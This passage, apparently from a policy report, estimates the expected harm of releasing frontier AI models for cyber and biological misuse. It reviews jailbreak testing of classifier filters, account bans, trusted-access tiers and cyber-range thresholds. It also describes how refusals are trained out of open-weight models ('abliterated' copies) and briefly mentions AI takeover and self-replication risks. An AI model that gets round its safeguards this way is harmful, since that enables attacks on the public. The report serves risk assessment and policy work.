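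Constant bans would slow the testers down and make the results erratic, so the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban.

The developer then converts the extra time into expected harm. If an attacker needs r requests and would normally make Q of them a day, the work takes r/Q days without safeguards. With safeguards it takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent evading them. The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later:

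chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance after r/Q days without them

Delay reduces harm because many attackers give up. In an invented example, attackers make ten attempts a year and each success causes $1 billion of damage. Half the attackers give up after two months and the other half after six. The safeguards double the time everything takes.

| | Success after 2 months | Success after 6 months | Average | Expected harm per year |
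|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0% | 2% | 1% | $100 million |
| Model without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 6% | $600 million |
| Model with safeguards | 0% | 4% | 2% | $200 million |

The model adds $500 million a year in expected harm without safeguards and $100 million with them. The exposure scalar is therefore 0.2, which the developer derived from a test of the safeguards instead of choosing it.

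Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts, so their method leaves out people who attack only because AI has made it easier. Extra attempts account for most of Anterola and colleagues' total. Clymer and colleagues also assume that attackers keep using the model however slow it becomes. If the safeguards in the example quadrupled the time, average success would fall to 0.5%, below the rate with no model. Real attackers would stop using the model, so an analyst should never let the estimated success rate fall below the rate without it.

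Safeguards can also fail suddenly after release, when far more people are looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer keep testing and correct any dangerous weakness within a month. In their example simulation, risk took three months to exceed the threshold after the safeguards collapsed, because attackers still needed time to do the work. That delay can't be relied on for an attack that takes a few days or needs only a few answers.

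As a last resort, the developer can withdraw the model. Anthropic did this in June 2026 after the US government declared the company's most advanced models a security risk and barred users outside the country, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026).

The safety case outlined by Clymer and colleagues depends on eleven claims at its lowest level, such as that the test requests represent what attackers would ask. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being true, there would be only a 57% chance that all eleven were true. Some could be false without pushing the risk over the threshold, because the developer chooses cautious values. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies an established method for judging how much confidence such an argument deserves. Its example is an inability case,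 which argues that a model can't provide serious help with cyber attacks. Developers can't make that argument for models that have already demonstrated the ability.

### Test results for filters

The best public evidence about filters concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on almost any request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that paid outside testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) looking for universal jailbreaks in a system that screens questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper concludes that the filters held up well.

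Testers spent about 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts against the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The paper gives a discovery rate of 0.00505 for high-risk vulnerabilities, which amounts to one discovery if the unit is discoveries per thousand attempts. This is a strong result, but one discovery in 1,736 hours is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about one every 310 hours. Even at the observed rate, 10,000 equally skilled people searching for two hours each would make about a dozen such discoveries.

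The exposure scalar requires the share of harm that remains, so a discovery rate can't be used for it directly. Anthropic has published a closer measure for cyber attacks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten multi-stage hacking challenges, under different levels of access.

| Access level | Result in 50 attempts | Success relative to no safeguards |
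|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt | 0% |
| Defence Access | Safeguards blocked 46, and 4 succeeded | 12% |
| Red Team Access | No blocks, and 34 succeeded | About 100% |

The last column compares each success rate with the 67.6% that the model achieved without safeguards, which gives a rough measurement of C. For ordinary customers, this measurement is far below the 0.45 to 0.60 that Anterola and colleagues assume for a filtered API. But even if the 50 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, or a C of about 10%. A determined attacker may also do better than a model working through a set of challenges. And the test covers hacking, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, fraud and other common crime, where a filter will have difficulty telling, for example, a fraudulent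 invoice from a real one.

C is close to 1 for customers with Red Team Access. If they also face no tight usage limits, monitoring alone would have to stop about 90% of misuse to match the published scalars for trusted access.

### Bans, detection and identity checks

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Its earlier disclosures report 1.45 million bans in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The nearly eightfold rise in 2026 could reflect more misuse, more customers, better detection or stricter enforcement. The bans also cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so most may be unrelated to dangerous attacks.

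Neither a count of bans nor a set of individual cases gives the detection failure rate, because nobody knows how many attackers went unnoticed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* welcomes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described biological misuse that it had detected and stopped. Those cases are good evidence that people try, but they can't show what share of those people succeed.

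A company could measure detection by hiring testers to imitate attackers without telling its monitoring staff. If the staff missed 10 of 100 testers, D would be about 10%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 18%. The company could also compare two independent detection systems. If one flags 100 attackers, the other flags 80, and 40 are on both lists, there are probably about 200 attackers in all. Together the systems caught 140 and missed about 60, so D is about 30%.

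For identity checks, the equivalent figure is the false-acceptance rate, the share of impostors whom the check lets through. Anterola and colleagues found that data on this rate is scattered among standards bodies, certification laboratories and security reports, and may not be public. Even an accurate rate can understate how many impostors get in, because they may apply more than once. If a check wrongly accepts 1% of impostors and each applies ten times, with an independent chance each time, nearly 10% will eventually get in, unless the company recognizes repeat applicants. The rate also leaves out attackers who apply under their own names.

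Wrongful bans are slightly better documented. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans (Anthropic, 2025). That is about 4% of appeals and 0.14% of bans, but the true error rate could be much higher because many people who lose an account never appeal.

### Trusted access in 2026

Several companies now give vetted security workers a less restricted model than the public gets. OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. By April it was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Members in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI may restrict such models when it can't see who is using them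 or why, for example when a customer requires it to keep no data.

OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Its access programme is now called Daybreak Access and has Blue and Red tiers. Individual members must pass a government ID check. Since September, they have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. The passkey makes a member's account harder to take over, so it reduces leakage, but it does not stop a member who intends harm.

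Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, which it announced in November, to be more cautious about users' intentions. Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that OpenAI also gave NATO access to its most advanced cyber model, and that NATO staff used AI agents in an exercise that month.

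Anthropic began more narrowly, offering Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations in April through Project Glasswing and later expanding the programme to roughly 200, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). At the time of the expansion, Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and that it knew of no other developer that did. By October, it was offering its newer Mythos models through the three levels of its Cyber Verification Program. The top level is for organizations that test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for that level with the US government.

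Each expansion gives more defenders access but also creates more accounts to protect. If each member organization had a 0.1% yearly chance of losing control of an account, the chance of at least one incident in a year would be about 5% with 50 members, 18% with 200 and over 99% with 5,000. The damage from each incident would depend on how quickly the company noticed it and closed the account.

The scalar also covers only one company's model. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a low-skill attacker who used several commercial AI services in one widespread campaign in February 2026. If an attacker rejected by one company can do the same work with a competitor's model, the rejection reduces the harm done through that company's product but not the total harm.

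### The cost to defenders

Filters and access checks also hinder legitimate work. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and these refusals probably fall mostly on people who work on sensitive subjects. If 1% of requests came from such people and they received all the refusals, the filters would refuse 5% of their requests.

The problem is worse in cybersecurity, because testing a flaw to repair it can look the same as preparing to exploit it. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards may block authorized work, such as confirming that a flaw is exploitable. Applicants wait a few days for Defence Access and a few weeks for Red Team Access. Individual researchers can apply only for Defence Access, the level at which safeguards blocked 46 of the 50 test attempts. Anthropic has also required members to let it retain their data, and some security firms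 may be unable to agree to this when they work on clients' confidential systems.

Small organizations may lose the most from restricted access. Gold (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argued in April that defensive tools shouldn't be reserved for the biggest companies. Anthropic argued for a slower approach but has since widened access too. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it announced $35 million in credits for open-source security work.

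Restricted access can still produce large benefits. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, and that Anthropic's own scans found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of them were critical or high severity. The figures come from a survey of only some partners, who classified flaws differently.

Under the published assumptions, moving from public to trusted access removes about $67.6 billion of harm a year. If trusted access preserved half the defensive benefit, public access would be better only if AI used for defence prevented more than about $135 billion of harm a year, or 27% of the $500 billion baseline. If trusted access preserved only a tenth, the threshold would be about $75 billion, or 15%. No published study measures the share that restricted programmes preserve, though companies could start measuring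 it by surveying the defenders they turn away.

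## Adjusting the estimate for published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, monitor their use or fix weaknesses discovered later, and anyone can alter the safeguards. Anterola and colleagues account for this with an exposure scalar of 2 for every attacker tier. At that value, publishing the weights of a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add $135.8 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime, twice the figure for a public API. The estimate ranges from $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion across the 90% interval for the baseline.

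The scalar of 2 is a guess, like the other scalars. Anterola and colleagues point out that attackers could retrain the model, remove its safety features and build it into automated tools. Those are good reasons for a scalar above 1, but not for choosing 2 over 1.2 or 10.

### One number for five kinds of attacker

The exposure formula multiplies four shares and adds leakage, so it can't easily produce a scalar of 2. The product of the shares is at most 1, and leakage would have to make up the rest. The formula works better if each term is a ratio to its value under a public API. For instance, if published weights gave attackers 20% more access, 30% more usable capability and 30% more freedom from detection, the scalar would be about 2. An auditor could then dispute each figure separately.

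The scalar probably also differs between tiers. An amateur who writes phishing emails through a public API has little to gain from a private copy. If the scalar were 1 for tiers 1 and 2 and stayed at 2 for the rest, the total would be $86 billion. Skilled groups may gain more, because they can retrain the model and keep their targets secret from the developer. Raising the scalar to 5 for the higher tiers only would bring the total to $141 billion, close to the published figure, but far more of the harm would come from attacks on large organizations.

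A scalar of 2 can also understate the effect of publishing weights, because companies often restrict their most capable models. Under the published assumptions, the estimated harm is $39.3 billion with a filtered API and $135.8 billion with published weights, about 3.5 times as much. Going from trusted access to published weights multiplies the harm by more than 400.

### Harm over several years

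The $135.8 billion estimate covers one year, but copies of published weights last indefinitely. A company can withdraw a hosted model if it finds the model is being used to do serious harm, but after publishing the weights it can only warn people. The next table compares a public API that closes after three months with three invented patterns of harm from published weights.

| Release | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
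|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API, withdrawn after three months | $17 billion | 0 | 0 | $17 billion |
| Weights, harm stays constant | $136 billion | $136 billion | $136 billion | $407 billion |
| Weights, harm halves each year | $136 billion | $68 billion | $34 billion | $238 billion |
| Weights, harm doubles and then halves | $136 billion | $272 billion | $136 billion | $543 billion |

Over three years, the published weights cause 14 to 32 times as much harm as the API. The ratio is 2 only if the API stays open for as long as attackers keep using the weights.

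A test on the day of release does not measure how harm changes afterward. Harm may fall because defenders repair the flaws that the model can find, or because attackers move to a newer model. It may rise because people improve the model or learn to use it better.

Running costs also matter. The UK AI Security Institute found that leading open models are much cheaper to run than closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. An attacker whose costs fall by three-quarters can afford four times as many attempts, or let the model work longer on each. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results on the 32-step cyber range by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. But not every open model is cheap to run, and a very large one might need more hardware than most amateurs could afford.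 They would have to rent the hardware from a hosting company, which could monitor them.

### Removing the safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says this retraining costs a few thousand dollars at most. Many attackers can avoid even that cost, because other people upload altered copies. Casper says a search of Hugging Face returns about 15,000 models with their refusals removed.

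Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, tested how much models would help someone prepare an attack. Almost a third of responses gave meaningful help, according to the abstract reprinted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test*. The test included "abliterated" models, which are open models altered so that they no longer refuse. CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that these had almost no guardrails left. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they retrain a model for a harmless purpose.

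Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe several methods, including training that makes a model resist later changes, encryption of the weights, and "unlearning", which is meant to erase dangerous knowledge. They judge all of these to be at an early stage. A safeguard on published weights has to withstand everyone who tries to remove it. If 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of succeeding, at least one almost certainly will, and that person can share the result with the rest.

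A developer can estimate the danger of publishing a model's weights by retraining the model for harmful use itself before release. In 2025, OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High thresholds. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. The result supported the decision to publish, but it shows only what OpenAI's own team could achieve with the methods of 2025.

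### How far open models lag behind

The harm from publishing a model also depends on what other models attackers could download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and the UK AI Security Institute both estimate how long open models take to match the best closed ones.

| Source | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
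| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The institute says the cyber lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag in general ability has grown from an earlier figure of three months, so the trend is less clear than the current size of the gap.

These figures may be too low. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. It finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's four-month figure, the real lag would be nearly eight months.

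### What one release adds

These lags make it possible to estimate the marginal risk of a single release. Suppose that a company publishes a model like Mythos Preview today, and that another developer would have published an equally capable one four months later. After those four months, attackers would have had such a model anyway, so the company's decision accounts for only a third of a year's harm:

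- Compared with withholding the model, publication adds $135.8 billion × 4/12, or about $45 billion.
- Compared with a public API, it adds ($135.8 billion − $67.9 billion) × 4/12, or about $23 billion.

These figures are only illustrative, because they depend on the guessed scalar and the $67.9 billion estimate. With the six-to-seven-month lag Epoch found for cyber, they rise to $68–79 billion compared with withholding and $34–40 billion compared with a public API.

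The calculation also assumes that the rival model is certain to appear. If there were a 25% chance that no equal open model would arrive within the year, the first figure would rise from $45 billion to about $68 billion. That chance is hard to judge because most of the leading open models are Chinese, and Özcan and colleagues mention doubts about whether China's government will keep letting companies publish their best models.

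Delay also gives defenders time to repair flaws, a benefit the simple calculation leaves out. If four extra months of repairs reduced the harm over the other eight months by 10%, publishing immediately would add another $9 billion in harm. According to The Decoder, the UK institute is concerned that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

The published lags also measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, but a company that already makes the best open model needs to know how soon the next open model will catch up with its own. If that takes one month, releasing the model adds about $11 billion in expected harm compared with withholding it, even if the best closed model is half a year ahead.

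### When every developer makes the same argument

A weakness of marginal reasoning is that companies can together add harm that none of them accepts responsibility for. Suppose four companies are each ready to publish an equally capable model on the same day. Each can argue that its release adds nothing, since the other three would enable the same attacks. If all four publish on that basis, together they add $135.8 billion a year in expected harm.

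The argument for marginal risk is still correct for a company that can't influence the others. If they will publish whatever it does, withholding its own model prevents no attacks and gives up the benefits. But companies do influence each other. A company may publish because it expects its rivals to, and stop if they stop. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic itself calls safety a "collective action problem", while OpenAI's framework uses marginal risk to account for other developers' behaviour.

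The right figure therefore depends on who is deciding. A company acting alone should estimate how its decision changes the harm, including any effect on its rivals. A regulator that can bind all four companies should use the full $135.8 billion, because it could prevent all of that harm. If someone wants to divide responsibility, the Shapley value gives each company an equal share of about $34 billion.

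Fixing the baseline in advance, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, also limits the excuse. If the baseline included only models that are already public, the first company to publish would be responsible for all of the added risk. Others could then publish equal models at little marginal risk, so each company would have a reason to wait for another to publish first. The rule still wouldn't stop open models from becoming more dangerous in small steps, so a regulator also needs a limit on total risk.

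### An estimate of deaths from open release

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates the harm from publishing models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He thinks this would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if nobody published such models and closed models had good safeguards.

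Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. He thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 requires either an increase of about 0.33 points or some chance of much deadlier outcomes. Greenblatt does expect a few very bad outcomes to account for much of the risk, partly because one widely reported attack might inspire others. He calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

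Righetti's model gives a similar answer for AI that passes both of its tests, about 50,000 added deaths a year if its results are lognormally distributed. In that model, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises by 0.9 percentage points, several times Greenblatt's increase, but a typical epidemic kills 2.5 million people, a twelfth of Greenblatt's figure. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because either estimate could be badly wrong about one input and still be close to the other estimate.

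It is also unclear whether open models have reached the level Greenblatt describes. Özcan and colleagues note that the May 2025 update of DeepSeek's open R1 model outscored Claude Opus 4, to which Anthropic had applied extra biological protections, on general benchmarks. But general benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps with weapons, and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no large benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. If models at Greenblatt's level are already public, most of the 100,000 deaths belong in the baseline, and another model at that level would add few.

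Greenblatt values the expected deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, based on $1 million to $10 million per life. He doubts the ordinary economic benefits of open release are that large. He still thinks publishing models at this level is probably better overall, because it could reduce the chance that humans lose control of far more powerful AI. Outside researchers could study and retrain the models, and the public would have a clearer idea of what AI can do.

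That conclusion depends on how likely the larger disaster is. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30% and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. If open release reduced that toll by one part in 16,000, it would prevent as many deaths as it causes in a year. But Greenblatt accepts that open models could also speed up the development of dangerous AI. An equally small increase in the toll would double the deaths from open release, and nobody can measure effects of this size.

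Greenblatt doesn't campaign for open release, and he thinks people worried about loss of control shouldn't campaign against it at this level of capability. He would probably oppose open release of models that could make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Open release would also be harder to defend for models that could speed up research on new biological weapons. It would have less benefit if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

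He also suggests that removing dangerous virology data from training might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, from 100,000 expected deaths to between 33,000 and 50,000. He adds that better screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of capability.

### The case for openness

Open weights have benefits that a hosted model can't fully provide. Users can adapt an open model to their own needs and collaborate more easily, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings and repeat each other's experiments on a version that no company can change or withdraw.

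Published weights also help defenders. A security firm can run an open model on a client's confidential systems without sending data to anyone, and a small hospital can use one without passing an access check. But to cancel the harm that published weights add in tiers 1 and 2, defensive AI would have to stop about 28% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed in those tiers, compared with 16% for a public API.

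Open models also give customers an alternative to a few large companies. The French developer Mistral presents them as a way for France to gain more control over its technology. Companies also have commercial motives for releasing open models, such as driving down the price of a rival's product to sell something else.

Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU economy, and another that open-source software contributes about 2.2% of GDP in the long run. Neither figure is about AI models, so this economic evidence is indirect. To offset $135.8 billion of harm, publishing a model would have to add roughly 0.1% to the world economy beyond what a closed version would add. That is possible for a widely used model, but nobody has measured the effect.

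### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations want how openly a model is released to depend on evidence of its safety. Most models could stay fully open. For a model that exceeds a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, they suggest letting only approved researchers download the weights, much as medical databases restrict access to patient records. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that lets them use it without receiving a copy.

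Approved downloads reduce the harm only if every recipient keeps the file secure. If 500 institutions receive the weights and each has a 0.1% yearly chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39%, and a leak has the same effect as publication. Keeping expected harm near $1 billion a year would require a combined chance below about 0.7%, or roughly one in 68,000 for each institution. Meta's LLaMA leaked within a week of its release to researchers, so that standard looks unrealistic for a very dangerous model. A sandbox avoids the problem but prevents some research that requires a full copy.

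Licences are weaker still. Meta's terms forbade military use, yet its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

Homeland Security News Wire's reprint includes two further proposals. Before publishing a model, developers would test how easily someone could strip out its refusals, and companies that host open models for paying customers would have legal duties of their own. Such duties could restore some monitoring of people who lack the hardware to run a model themselves, but they wouldn't affect an attacker with a private copy.

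### Predicting the first major attack

Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) make nine falsifiable predictions in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October. They consider how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. According to the Harvard Gazette interview, they define a major event as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

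In that interview, Casper says the first such attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He thinks the risk will become credible within months or a year or two, if it isn't already. He expects that an open model could match Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at hacking by around Christmas 2026, because open models tend to be about six months behind.

The forecast about timing is easy to check by testing new open models. The forecast about the source of an attack is harder to get wrong, since it excludes only closed models with good safeguards. Knowing whether an attacker had used an open model or a closed model with weak safeguards would still be useful, because it bears directly on the open-weight scalar. Investigators may struggle to find out, because a private copy of a model leaves records only on the attacker's machines, while a company that hosts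 a model can search its records for the attacker's account.

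## Turning the estimate into a threshold that outsiders can check

Outsiders can repeat a test more easily than they can check a dollar estimate built on assumptions. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a trigger based on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completed the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using no more than 100 million tokens per run. They call this a minimum floor because it would apply to every company and any company could set a stricter threshold.

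Higher rungs would cover models that find and exploit software flaws on their own, and models that break into hardened targets without help. For the flaw-finding rung, the paper suggests CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must show it can exploit a real flaw. The best score on the full set was about 20%. The flaws in CyberGym are already catalogued, so a high score would be only indirect evidence that a model can discover new ones. The paper also cites a system of AI agents that found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and counts this result as passing the rung for such software. It doesn't give the scores that would trigger the higher rungs, or say which safeguards each rung would require.

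### Whether the trigger follows from expected harm

This trigger does not follow from the dollar estimate. In the harm table, a model that never completes the range still adds $49.9 billion a year under public access, about 50 times the $1 billion reference point. A model that completes it in one run out of ten adds $52.9 billion, only 6% more. A rule based on total harm would have required safeguards well before a model crossed the floor.

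An analyst could get a trigger from the same table by counting only the harm from attacks on large firms. That harm equals $30 billion times the completion rate, so it reaches the $1 billion limit at a rate of about 3.3%. Across the 90% interval for the cybercrime baseline, the trigger ranges from 1.7% to 17%. It would also depend on the release condition. Under the paper's assumptions for trusted access, even a model that always completed the range would add only about $0.27 billion in harm through these attacks, so the harm would stay below the limit at any completion rate.

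Anterola and colleagues say their floor would stand even if the dollar figures changed. No model released before 2026 had completed the range, so they regard the first completions as a real change in ability. They also think a line between zero and anything above it will be harder to dispute than a line at, say, 5%.

But the point at which models first succeed depends on how hard the range is. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. If the range had been 16 steps long, models would probably have first succeeded two months earlier. Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds, but here the estimate only shows why network intrusion matters, and the test's design determines the threshold.

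### What ten runs can show

The paper uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates a confidence interval from the number of successes and failures, to decide whether a completion rate is distinguishable from zero. The trigger applies if the lower end of the interval is above zero. A single success, even a lucky one, always meets this condition, however many runs the testers make, because a model with a true rate of zero could never succeed. For example, one success in ten runs gives a 95% interval of about 0.25% to 45%.

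The next table shows how likely a model is to trigger the rule, assuming that the runs are independent.

| True completion rate | Chance of triggering in 10 runs | Chance of triggering in 59 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% |
| 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

Missing a capable model is a more serious problem than a lucky run. With ten runs, a model that completes the attack 5% of the time will fail to set off the trigger 60% of the time. No successes in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%, and no successes in 15 with up to about 22%. Anterola and colleagues list models with those results as having rates below 5%, but these are too few runs to establish that. Anterola and colleagues also require testers to fix the number of runs in advance but don't say how many, so a company that wanted to avoid the trigger could choose a small number.

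Testers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds in 5% of runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so 59 such runs would cost about $5,000, which is affordable.

There is a good case for acting on a single success, because attackers can retry too. If a model completes an attack 1% of the time and failed attempts go unpunished, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success and cost about $8,500 at the same price per attempt. The rule would be clearer without the confidence interval. Any verified completion would trigger safeguards, and a company could claim that its model was below the floor only after 59 runs with no completions.

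A regulator that wanted evidence of a minimum success rate could instead require the lower end of the interval to exceed 5%. At the two-sided 95% level, that takes three successes in ten runs or eight in 59. GPT-5.5's initial two successes in ten runs would not have met this stricter trigger.

### Fixing the budget and the set-up

The result depends on the token budget as well as the number of runs, because models get further on the range with more tokens. A model that fails at 100 million tokens may succeed at a billion, so a company could keep its model below the floor by testing with a smaller budget.

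A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and memory during a test, so a common threshold requires every model to be tested with the same one. On CyberGym, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset of the tasks with OpenAI's own harness, while the best result on the full public set was about 20%. The models and tasks also differed, so these figures don't show how much the harness contributed.

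The version of the model can also change between tests. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model) completed it in six of ten. Two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also became the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, so it was probably more capable. Developers should therefore test the version they intend to release and repeat the test when they replace it.

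A fixed token budget makes results comparable, but it will gradually stop representing what attackers can afford. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model, cost $1.19. One run with Opus 4.6 costs as much as 71 of those runs. Testers could keep the 100-million-token budget for the trigger and also report results for a fixed amount of money, such as $1,000.

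### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anterola and colleagues use two releases to show what a common floor would change. Anthropic presented Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. In their account, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High", introduced safeguards, launched a trusted-access programme and published its test results. Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. The proposed floor would have applied to both models.

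The two models were closer in April than this suggests, because the six completions came from the newer Mythos checkpoint. The version AISI reported on in April completed the range three times, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* confirms that GPT-5.5 completed it twice. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, at 71.4% compared with 68.6%, a gap that The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes as within the margin of error. In AISI's later tests, GPT-5.5 completed the range in three of ten attempts.

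The contrast between the companies' responses is also overstated. OpenAI's trusted-access programme predated GPT-5.5, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations even though no cyber threshold in its policy required it.

The companies differed mainly in how far outsiders could hold each to its decision. OpenAI had published a threshold in advance, so outsiders could ask whether GPT-5.5 had reached it and whether the promised safeguards were in place. Anthropic had made no equivalent promise, so it could have widened access without breaking one. A shared minimum standard would have let outsiders ask the same question of both companies.

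### Whether the floor still separates models

By the summer of 2026, completing The Last Ones was no longer unusual. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed the range in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, the best of them in six and seven attempts out of ten.

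The lowest rung therefore still separates leading models from weaker ones, but it puts very different models in the same group:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine exploited to run the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

The models also perform differently in tests on real products. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, runs FrontierCyber, a test suite that uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports no verified successes for Kimi K3 on the suite. The company's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

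The lowest rung is still useful for a model like Kimi K3, because Moonshot planned to publish its weights and the trigger for an open model has to apply before publication. Moonshot published the weights after the agencies' assessment, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced results from a range suited to the top rung. The range, Zero Energy, simulates a company with strong security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so Zero Energy separates models that The Last Ones may not. Anews reports that the results supported placing both Astra models at OpenAI's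 "Critical" level.

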